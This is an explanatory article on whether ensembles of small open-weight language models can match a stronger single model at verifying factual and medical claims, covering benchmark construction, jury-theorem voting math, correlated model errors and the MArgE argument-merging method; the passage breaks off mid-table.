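# Ensembles of open-weight language models against one stronger judge for checking factual and medical claims

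## The claims, the models and the three comparisons

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a claim is true or false. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. A user can give it a claim, such as "Coughing can effectively stop a heart attack", and ask for a verdict. One strong model can decide alone, or several weaker models, called an ensemble, can each judge the claim. A rule then combines their outputs into a single verdict, and the simplest such rule is a majority vote. Researchers have tested ensembles of small, freely available models against single stronger ones on factual and medical claims, and the results depend a good deal on exactly what they compared.

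### Verdicts from memory

In most of these tests the models have no search engine or documents, so they judge claims using only what they retained from training and whatever reasoning they can do at the time. Much automated fact-checking relies on retrieved evidence instead. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that fetched evidence from Wikipedia or a knowledge base and then classified the claim as supported or refuted. Such a system checks only whether the text supports the claim, and it can do this correctly even when the text is out of date. Its mistakes come from fetching the wrong passage or misreading the right one, whereas a model working from memory goes wrong because it never learned the fact, learned a popular falsehood instead, or combined true facts incorrectly.

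*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) classes MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, as open domain, meaning the answer has to come from outside the question. It classes PubMedQA, another medical question set, as closed domain, meaning the model is given the abstract of a research article and infers yes, no or maybe from it.

The tests below use open claims, some of which come with background. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, distinguish unconditioned verification, where the judge receives only the claim, from conditioned verification, where the judge also receives some context and takes it as true. Even with context, the model needs knowledge that the text doesn't contain. For example, a patient's temperature and urine results do not identify the microbe responsible,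 so the model has to draw on medical knowledge to judge a claim about it.

### Why use several small models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used three such models: Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral, from the French company of the same name (7 billion), and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion). Its stronger model was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI runs on its own servers and sells by the amount of text processed. All four date from 2024 and are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their absolute scores matter less now than how the three open-weight models as a group compare with GPT-4o mini.

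One attraction of the three small models is that they need little hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, a common form of compression, their weights take up roughly ten gigabytes in total and fit on a single high-end gaming card. Freedman and colleagues ran their experiments on two such cards. A hospital that runs the models itself also protects patients' privacy, because it need not send their histories to an outside company. A downloaded model stays the same when its developer raises prices or retires a version. This makes studies easier to replicate, which Wadhwa and colleagues give as one reason for choosing open models.

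These advantages are not guaranteed. Three models that each write out arguments may use more computation than one model that answers in a word. If a commercial model then scores those arguments, as GPT-4o mini does in MArgE (a method that merges arguments from several models into one verdict by formula), the text still goes to an outside company, and the user still depends on that supplier.

### From questions to claims

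The claims come from three older question sets, each built to expose a different weakness.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. It tests for what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model produces because its training text made them likely. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and removed those it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, and they used the experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. Their standard of truth is strict, so the astrological claim "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. At release, larger models did worse than smaller ones because they had learned the misconceptions better. That pattern has not held, and on claims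 made from this set, Wadhwa and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 81.6% when asked directly, against 62.2% for one with 3 billion.

One question is "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?", and GPT-3 replied that it can help. The corresponding claim is "Coughing can effectively stop a heart attack", which is labelled false.

StrategyQA tests multi-step inference on questions that do not state the steps. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected 2,780 yes-or-no questions from crowd workers. To answer the title question, a model has to work out that it needs to compare the dates of Aristotle's life with the date of the laptop's invention. The typical question takes about three steps. During collection, the researchers tried each new question on small models and rejected it if at least four of five solved it,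 or if all three in a second group did. The title question becomes the claim "Aristotle used a laptop", which is false, and "Would a monocle be appropriate for a cyclop?" becomes a true claim.

MedQA draws on medical licensing examinations. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered its 12,723 English questions from real and mock American exams. Each question has four options. Some ask for a single fact, but many describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the right treatment. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia, which does not grow in an ordinary urine culture. When the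 question is turned into a claim, the case history becomes the background and the statement to judge is "The most likely cause of this patient's symptoms is *Chlamydia trachomatis*". A false version of the claim names the syphilis bacterium instead.

Freedman and colleagues converted the question-answer pairs into statements because their models had performed poorly when judging a question and an answer side by side. Language models rewrote each pair, and the researchers checked and corrected the statements by hand. They named the resulting sets TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and MedClaim. MedClaim items include the patient's case, while items in the other two sets stand alone. The rewriting also changes the medical task, because an examination candidate sees four options and can eliminate three, whereas a model given one claim about the "most likely" cause has to generate the rival diagnoses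 unaided.

Each main test set holds 250 true and 250 false claims, so guessing or always answering "true" scores 50%. Ng and colleagues and Wadhwa and colleagues used the same balance. This makes scores easy to read but a poor guide to performance in the field, where the mix is rarely even. For example, if 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both true and false claims will flag 40 false claims and 190 true ones.

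### Faults in the sets

Some of the labels are wrong, or at least arguable. Lin and colleagues had an outside reader choose between a true and a false answer on 100 TruthfulQA questions, and the reader disagreed with them on 7%. A second person answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that both people made mistakes, so the real rate of bad labels would be lower. For StrategyQA, Geva and colleagues had experts review 100 answers. The experts agreed with 94, disagreed with 2, and found the other 4 ambiguous or impossible to settle. Even a question that looks clear can be arguable. "Can one spot helium?" is labelled no because the gas is colourless, but astronomers first noticed helium by its light in the spectrum of the Sun.

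Wrong labels mostly shrink the measured gap between judges. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, a judge whose true accuracy is *a* will score *a*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*. With *e* at 6.5%, judges with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 84.8% and 76.1%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.7. The order could flip only if one judge tended to make the same errors as the label-writers. The manual check during rewriting may also have caught some of the bad items.

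The wording of TruthfulQA can also give answers away. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, traced the problem to their own answer lists. Many of the wrong options paraphrase one another, so a model that picks the odd one out does much better than chance. They released a version with only two options. According to *judging by the cover*, a web page on an audit of the set, a simple statistical classifier can still tell true answers from false ones in that version without seeing the question, using six features of wording that include negations, hedging and length.

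The odd-one-out trick cannot work on TruthfulClaim, because the judge sees one claim at a time. Differences in wording could still survive the rewriting, for example if true statements are more hedged than false ones. But the decision tree and the classifier learned their cues from the labels, while the models in these tests get no labelled examples, so they can use only the associations between wording and truth that they already have. Training a classifier on the text of the claims alone would show how much the wording still gives away, and it would take little effort.

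For StrategyQA, the nearest evidence is a baseline in the original paper. A model trained on the dataset and shown only the question scored 63.6%, compared with 53.9% for always giving the more common answer. The model scored 70.7% when it was also given the right Wikipedia paragraphs. Some of the initial gain of about ten points surely came from knowledge the model already had, but the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of clues in the phrasing.

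Exposure in training is harder to measure. Both sets went online with their answers in 2021, so a model trained on web text from 2023 or 2024 may well have been trained on them. Turning a question into a statement makes word-for-word recall less useful, but a model can still use an answer it has memorized. Comparisons between models would still be valid if every model gained equally, but a larger model probably retains more of its training data, which would favor the single strong judge. MedQA has the same problem, and newer models score close to its ceiling, as the section on medical examination questions discusses.

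### Three comparisons

There are at least three ways to judge whether the ensemble wins. Someone who hopes to do without the stronger model needs to know how the ensemble alone compares with it. Someone who already pays for the stronger model needs to know whether adding the ensemble improves the results. Anyone about to run three models needs to know whether together they beat the best one of them, because if they do not, there is no reason to run the other two.

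The three comparisons can give different results in the same experiment. In an invented example, three small models score 70%, 66% and 64%, and their majority vote scores 73%. The stronger model scores 80% alone and 83% after reading the small models' arguments.

| Comparison | Scores | Difference | Does the ensemble help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble alone against the stronger model | 73% and 80% | −7 points | No |
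| Ensemble plus stronger model against the stronger model alone | 83% and 80% | +3 points | Yes |
| Ensemble against its own best member | 73% and 70% | +3 points | Yes |

In this experiment, combining small models improves accuracy, but small models still cannot replace the large one. An ensemble can also beat the large model but not its own best member. If the best small model scores 82% and voting with weaker models lowers accuracy to 81%, the ensemble beats the large model's 80% but is a waste of effort, because the best small model does better by itself.

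Which comparison a published result belongs to depends on whether the stronger model contributed to the ensemble's verdict and how the experimenters picked the best member. In every version of MArgE that Ng and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini rates the small models' arguments, and in some versions it also rates the claim. Even the versions where it rates only the arguments do not quite test an ensemble alone. Experimenters usually pick the best member by scoring all the models on the test claims, so part of the top scorer's lead is luck. If three models were all truly 70% accurate, with unrelated errors, the top score on 500 claims would average nearly 72%. An ensemble that only ties with the top score may therefore be a little better than any of its members.

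### Sampling error on 500 claims

Chance affects the other comparisons too, because a different sample of 500 claims would have given a somewhat different score. For a judge at 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 3.5 points either way. At 60%, nearer to where small models score on medical claims, it is 4.3 points. The difference between two judges is even less certain. If both scored near 80% on separate sets of 500 claims, the interval on the gap between them would be about 5 points either way, so the 3-point gains in the table could be due to chance.

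But the judges normally check the same claims, so a paired test can compare them using only the claims on which one is right and the other wrong. In the invented experiment, the stronger model gets 400 claims right alone and 415 with help. If the help corrects 25 mistakes and introduces 10, the gain of 3 points has an interval of about 2.3 points either way and is unlikely to be due to chance. If the help corrects 65 mistakes and introduces 50, the gain is still 3 points, but the interval widens to 4.2 points either way, and the help may be worthless.

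A reader cannot tell these two cases apart from accuracy figures alone and needs the counts of disagreements. Ng and colleagues report no significance test, but they do report standard deviations in accuracy of up to 1.9 points over three runs of their method. These measure the randomness in the models' outputs on a fixed set of 500 claims. They don't measure how much the results depend on which claims were in the set, so a lead that repeats closely from run to run could still be due to the selection of claims.

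## What voting theory predicts, and how often different models make the same mistakes

The idea that several fallible judges can be reliable together goes back to a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so that one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as an odd-sized group gets larger, and it approaches certainty.

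If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three, 75.3% in a group of eleven and about 98% in a group of 101. If *p* is below one half, extra voters make the majority less accurate.

Real models differ in accuracy, but three of them are still easy to handle. Call their accuracies *a*, *b* and *c*. The majority is right when exactly two are right or when all three are, and if they are independent these probabilities add up to

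*ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*.

The same formula shows when a vote can beat its best member. Accuracy can be written as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Three independent voters beat the best of them only if the other two's odds, multiplied together, exceed the best one's odds. A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. Adding two models that are right 60% of the time would make the vote less accurate than that model alone, because their odds are 1.5 each and multiply to 2.25. Adding two at 70% would make it more accurate, because their odds multiply to about 5.4.

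### The vote of Llama, Mistral and Phi

Ng and colleagues used a plain majority vote of their three open-weight models as a baseline for MArgE. The accuracies below all come from a prompt that asks the model to think step by step, so each model can be compared with the vote. The last two rows are calculated from those accuracies.

| | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.0% | 65.2% | 56.4% |
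| Mistral | 69.4% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63.6% | 61.2% | 57.6% |
| Actual majority vote | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Vote if the three were independent | 75.9% | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| Independent voters needed to match GPT-4o mini | 5 | 11 | about 30 |

The formula, which assumes the models' errors are unrelated, predicts an accuracy of 0.493 + 0.452 + 0.441 − 0.627 = 0.759 for TruthfulClaim. The actual vote was less accurate than predicted by 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim, 3.8 on StrategyClaim and 2.6 on MedClaim. If the errors were unrelated, a vote on 500 claims would fall within about 2.2 points of the prediction 95% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for any of the three shortfalls, and the models were wrong on the same claims more often than chance would produce.

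Because of this, the ensemble did not consistently beat its best member. Independent votes would have beaten the best of the three models by 4.9, 2.8 and 2.0 points on the three sets. The actual vote beat it by 1.4 points on TruthfulClaim and lost to it by 1.0 and 0.6 points on the other two.

Shared mistakes explain much less of the gap with GPT-4o mini. On MedClaim the vote trailed it by 19 points, and fully independent errors would have recovered only 2.6 of them. The larger problem is that each small model is barely better than chance on these claims, so combining three of them helps little. Matching GPT-4o mini would take about 30 independent voters of the same average accuracy, since 29 would reach 75.97%, just short of it, and 31 would reach 76.7%. On TruthfulClaim, by contrast, five independent voters at the trio's average accuracy of 68% would already reach 80.9%.

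The odds test also shows when adding the small models' votes to GPT-4o mini's could improve accuracy. On MedClaim, GPT-4o mini's odds are 3.17 and the odds of the two best small models multiply to only 1.76, so a three-way vote would be worse than GPT-4o mini alone even if the models shared no errors. The same is true on StrategyClaim, where GPT-4o mini's odds are 3.85 and the product is 2.96. On TruthfulClaim, the product is 5.55 and GPT-4o mini's odds are 4.05, so a vote of GPT-4o mini, Llama and Mistral would beat GPT-4o mini alone and reach 82.8% if their errors were independent. Adding small models to a much stronger one therefore requires a method other than equal voting.

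### Why separate models err together

Models that vote without seeing one another's answers can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is a mistake to treat voters as independent just because they don't communicate. Jurors who never speak to each other can all believe the same lying witness. Developers train language models on overlapping text from the web, so a falsehood that is common there, of the kind TruthfulQA collects, is likely to reach all of them. A shared tendency to answer "true" when unsure would also make their errors coincide, because the models would all fail on false claims.

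One way to restore independence is to consider a single kind of claim at a time. Among claims that share the same misleading background, the models' remaining errors may well be unrelated. But each model is wrong more often than right on those claims, so the competence premise fails. The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between independence and competence, and argues that realistic decisions almost never satisfy both.

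An invented example shows how this affects a vote. Suppose 80% of claims are straightforward and each model gets 80% of them right, while the other 20% are popular misconceptions and each model gets only 20% of those right. Within each kind of claim, the models err independently. A single model scores 68% overall, which is also the average of Llama, Mistral and Phi on TruthfulClaim. Three models voting score 73.8%. Even a thousand models voting would score only 80%, because they would get nearly every straightforward claim right and nearly every misconception wrong.

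Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that, under weaker premises than Condorcet's, large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible. For models, the size of the improvement must still be measured.

### The effective number of votes

The usual measure starts from the correlation between two judges' errors. Each judge gets a column with a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, and the correlation is between the two columns. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of items and the correlation is zero. If both are wrong on 17%, the correlation is about 0.38. If they are wrong on exactly the same items, it is 1.

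For *k* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation *r*, the effective number of votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for people who resemble their neighbors. Averaging *k* independent measurements divides their variance by *k*, but averaging *k* correlated ones reduces it less. The formula gives the number of independent measurements that would reduce the variance by the same amount. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges when *r* is 0, and to only one when *r* is 1.

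As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.39, the limit is about 2.6 votes, however many judges are added. An ensemble could therefore reach the 30 votes that MedClaim would require only if the average correlation were below about 0.033.

The effective number of votes measures how steady the panel's average is, but it does not translate directly into accuracy. A panel with two effective votes can score above or below its best member, depending on how accurate the others are. The measure also counts shared difficulty as correlation. In the invented example, the models err independently within each kind of claim, but their errors correlate at 0.26 overall because they are all wrong more often on the misconceptions.

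### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this measure to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models performed natural language inference, which usually means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item, and the most common human label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of ChaosNLI's three parts, split equally among items with high, moderate and low human agreement.

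On MNLI, the main part, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. Five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added only about 0.22.

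Kohli then ran the same judges on RewardBench, where each judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt. The last column below comes from a simulation of nine judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones, but whose errors are independent of one another.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
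| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. Picking the best judge after seeing the results slightly overstates its accuracy, but that effect is too small to explain its 6.5-point lead over the panel on SNLI. These results compare a panel with its own best member, so they don't contradict the 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of smaller judges outperformed a large judge that was not a member.

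The simulated column needs more caution. Kohli let the simulated judges find some items harder than others, but sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them. An item that people find easy but models consistently misread therefore counts as easy in the simulation. This makes 94% the score of a panel with no shared blind spots, and nobody has shown that any choice of existing models could come near it.

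Using models from different developers helped very little. The two OpenAI models correlated at 0.437 and the two Meta models at 0.435, against an average of 0.389 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. The strongest models tend to fail on the same hard items, so picking the best from each company favors models that make the same mistakes.

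Unanimous verdicts were also wrong much more often than they would have been if the judges were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. With independent judges, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, on which the panel was right only 63.1% of the time. A user could reasonably send split verdicts to a person for review, but should not assume that the unanimous ones are correct.

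Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. In Ng and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of prompt raised the vote's accuracy on all three claim sets, so reasoning can make a panel more accurate without making its models more independent.

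### Weighted votes and Dawid-Skene estimation

A majority vote counts all judges equally. Kohli tested a simple alternative, weighting each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers, and found almost no gain. On items not used to set the weights, the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2% on MNLI and did not change on the other three datasets.

Dawid-Skene estimation, a method from 1979, needs no known answers. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates how often each judge confuses one label with another. It then uses those estimates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The method gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, made no difference on RewardBench, and lost 0.1 on SNLI and 1.3 on MNLI. It can make results worse because it assumes that judges err independently for any given correct label. When several judges share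 a mistake, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives them more weight.

Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel on any dataset. A third method, which used the correlations to give less weight to judges that repeat each other, did better on RewardBench. It raised the panel's accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1%, still below the best single judge's 95.5%. On AlphaNLI it lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%.

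Dropping judges worked about as well as weighting them. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it most, by 1.3 points. Gemini was not the weakest judge, but it was closely correlated with Claude and GPT-4o, and the three together could give a shared error three of the five votes needed for a majority.

### Choosing members from a pool of 32

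In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 newer models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They again used 1,000 items from each of the same three parts of ChaosNLI. The 32 judges provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. More than tripling the panel did not add effective votes, as the ceiling predicts.

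Li and colleagues also compared the judges with the full spread of human answers instead of only the most common label. If 60 people choose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, a judge that picks the second is closer to human opinion than one that picks the third, though both count as wrong under the simpler scoring. The panel reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people would, depending on the dataset. Measured by how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, the panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. Both ranges are somewhat higher than the two votes the panel was worth when verdicts were scored only as right or wrong.

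The full panel beat the best single model on one of the three datasets. It scored 68.6% on MNLI, 86.5% on SNLI and 93.0% on AlphaNLI, while the best single models scored 72.0%, 85.3% and 93.5%. A panel of the five most accurate models beat the best single model on all three, with 73.3%, 86.9% and 93.8%. Much of the full panel's loss on MNLI therefore came from its weaker members, and a small panel of models close in quality can still gain some accuracy from voting with two effective votes.

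However, a weaker model that makes different mistakes can add more to a vote than a stronger one that repeats the other models' verdicts. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five and of seven models, over three million in all for each dataset, and always found some that were both more accurate and more varied than the panel of top scorers. They could reach such panels by swapping at most two members. On SNLI, for example, they started with the seven most accurate models and replaced those ranked first and fourth with those ranked 30th and 32nd. Accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%, and the measure of variety rose by 52%. In the swaps they chose for variety, the models they removed always ranked in the top six, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

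The accuracy gains are small and probably inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the panels from several thousand candidates using the same items they scored them on. The swaps they chose for variety raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. When they repeated the search on the full datasets with six of the models replaced, the gains in variety remained at 24% to 48%, but the accuracy gains shrank to 0.03 to 0.26 points. When assembling an ensemble, it therefore makes sense to check which items each model gets wrong before choosing a panel, and then to test the panel on new items.

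Choosing models from different developers is a poor substitute for that check. Li and colleagues compared random nine-model panels with nine-model panels that had at most one model per developer. Median variety was the same on MNLI and about 2% higher on the other two datasets when they limited panels this way.

### Hundreds of models on examination questions

Language inference tests how models read sentences, and errors in recalling facts could in principle overlap less. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used existing answers from two public leaderboards to study multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. One leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

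On the first leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, with four options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than random choice would predict. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

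Pairs of models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often, by 7 points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second, with other features held constant. On the first, sharing a base architecture added a further 8 points. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even across companies and architectures. If that pattern holds for true-or-false claims, small models have one advantage in a vote, because their errors overlap less than those of the strongest models, but they also make more errors.

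This measure does not carry over directly to claim verification, because two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim must have given the same answer. The more often models are wrong about the same claim, the less a vote helps. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it examined got the same 160 questions wrong, out of about 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge exam set. No rule for combining the models' chosen answers could have got those questions right, though they make up little more than 1% of the set.

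*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) tested how often a majority vote of three models beats the best of the three. Kim ran 30 models on a sample of MMLU-Pro and formed all 4,060 possible groups of three. The vote beat the best member in 10% of the groups. This figure rose to 19% when he chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, which removes the best member's advantage of being chosen in hindsight. When he repeated the test with 29 models on TruthfulQA, the vote won in at most about 8% of groups.

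Most of those groups mix strong and weak models, and the odds test predicts that a vote will fail when one member is far ahead. Llama, Mistral and Phi are closer to one another than the models in a typical group, so the low percentages don't predict how they would do. Donghwan Kim also found that in every group the best member missed some questions that another member got right. Each group therefore had the knowledge to beat its best member, but voting seldom used it because the model that was right was usually in the minority.

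### How far the measurements apply to factual claims

The figure of two effective votes comes mainly from language inference, where answers are scored against the most common human label rather than an independent fact. Some ChaosNLI items are ambiguous, so when nine models agree on a reading that 35 of 100 people also chose, calling it a shared error is partly a convention. Kohli found that on 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, no label had the support of half the annotators. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole effect, because the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

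Wrong labels also raise the measured correlation between judges' errors, especially for accurate judges. If two judges are each right on about 90% of true-or-false claims, their errors are independent, and 5% of the labels are wrong, their measured correlation is 0.25. This happens because both judges are usually right on the mislabelled claims, and both are then marked wrong. For two judges who are right 68% of the time, the same labels produce a correlation of only 0.03. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the reported overlap between strong models, but they can explain very little of the shortfall in the votes of Llama, Mistral and Phi.

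A test with differently built judges suggests that errors overlap outside language inference too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers and write no text. All of them checked nine sets of material, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, against lists of criteria. One set came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. When the first decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, where independent errors would give 50%. For the second, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The Decider is a retrained version of a Qwen language model, so it shares much of its origin with ordinary language models despite its different form of output. The judgments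 were again scored against human raters, who on most of the sets were grading quality on a scale.

The closest evidence on factual and medical claims is still the vote of the three small models. The vote scored above its average member by 4.4 points on TruthfulClaim, 1.9 on StrategyClaim and 0.5 on MedClaim. If the models' errors had been independent, the gains would have been 7.9, 5.8 and 3.2 points. The vote therefore achieved more than half of that gain on common misconceptions and about a sixth of it on medical claims, though these shares are rough because each set has only 500 claims. The correlations between the models' errors would be easy to calculate from their verdicts and would show whether replacing one of the three could help.

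## How arguments from several models are merged into one verdict

A majority vote ignores the models' reasons, so two wrong guesses outvote one answer based on the relevant fact. Merging the models' arguments can let the correct answer prevail, as long as the system can tell good arguments from bad ones. MArgE uses GPT-4o mini to make that distinction.

### One model arguing both sides

MArgE extends a single-model method that Freedman and colleagues call an argumentative large language model. The model first writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. For the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough, the supporting argument might be that milk is a traditional remedy, and the attacking argument that no scientific study has confirmed that it helps. The model can omit either argument if it finds no convincing one.

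It then rates each argument from 0% to 100%, based on its accuracy and how well it supports or refutes the claim. A formula combines these ratings, called base scores, into a final strength for the claim. The claim counts as true if its strength is above 0.5.

A tree with only these two arguments has a depth of 1. At depth 2, the model also writes one argument supporting and one attacking each of them, which makes six in all. An argument then has less effect on the claim if the argument attacking it is convincing.

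Freedman and colleagues tried three prompts for writing arguments and three for rating them. Accuracy varied widely with the prompts' wording, and they kept the pair with the best average.

### The DF-QuAD formula

The DF-QuAD formula comes from software that helps engineers settle design debates. In *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, Rago, Toni and colleagues give the example of whether a building management system or the occupants should control a room's ventilation. Under an earlier formula, an option with very strong attackers and no supporter could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could make its strength jump. DF-QuAD is called "discontinuity-free" because it removes such jumps.

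It first combines the arguments on each side. If the supporters have strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, their combined strength is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ).

The attackers' combined strength, *A*, works the same way, and a side with no arguments has a strength of 0. The formula then moves the claim up or down from its base score *b*:

- if *S* is at least *A*, the claim ends at *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*);
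- if *A* is greater than *S*, it ends at *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*).

Suppose a claim starts with a score of 0.5, and it has two supporting arguments scored 0.80 and 0.65 and one attacking argument scored 0.35. The combined support is 1 − 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.93. Subtracting the attack leaves a net support of 0.58. The claim's score moves 58% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.79, which counts as true.

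In a deeper tree, the calculation starts at the bottom. If the 0.80 supporter has an attacker of strength 0.65 and no supporters, its strength drops to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.28. The combined support for the claim then falls to about 0.75, and the claim ends at 0.70.

If each argument's strength is the probability of an independent event, a side's combined strength is the probability that at least one of those events occurs. The scores don't have to be interpreted as probabilities, but doing so shows that the formula treats every argument as new information.

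### Arguments from three models

Ng and colleagues let each model write up to three arguments about the claim and decide how many support it and how many oppose it. Each argument is one sentence of under 30 words. At depth 2, each model writes up to three more arguments about each of its own. Three models can therefore produce up to 9 arguments at depth 1 and 27 more at depth 2, for a total of 36.

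The number of arguments on each side also carries information, because the models choose which side to argue. Ng and colleagues instruct Llama and Phi to decide whether the claim is likely to be true and then argue mostly for that side, so the balance of arguments in these two models' trees is close to a vote. They ask Mistral only to consider both sides. They also tell Phi to treat a partly false claim as false, which probably makes it more likely to attack the claim. For medical claims, they tell Llama in a separate prompt that it is not giving medical advice, which makes it less likely to refuse.

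The simplest way to merge the trees is to put all the arguments under one copy of the claim, which Ng and colleagues call simple union. This can give a different verdict from evaluating each tree separately and taking a majority vote. Suppose the claim starts at a score of 0.5, Llama writes one supporter that scores 0.95, and Mistral and Phi each write one attacker that scores 0.65. Evaluated separately, the trees give a majority vote of "false", two to one. In the merged tree, the support is 0.95 and the combined attack is 0.88, so the claim ends at 0.54 and counts as true.

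After the merger, GPT-4o mini judges whether each argument is relevant, factual and unambiguous, given the claim or the argument it responds to. It then assigns the argument one of seven labels, each with a fixed score. Ng and colleagues use an outside scorer, instead of having each model score its own arguments, to reduce systematic bias.

| Label for an argument | Base score | Weight if the claim starts at 0.5 |
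|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.95 | 4.3 |
| Almost certain | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| Quite certain | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Moderately certain | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Slightly certain | 0.35 | 0.6 |
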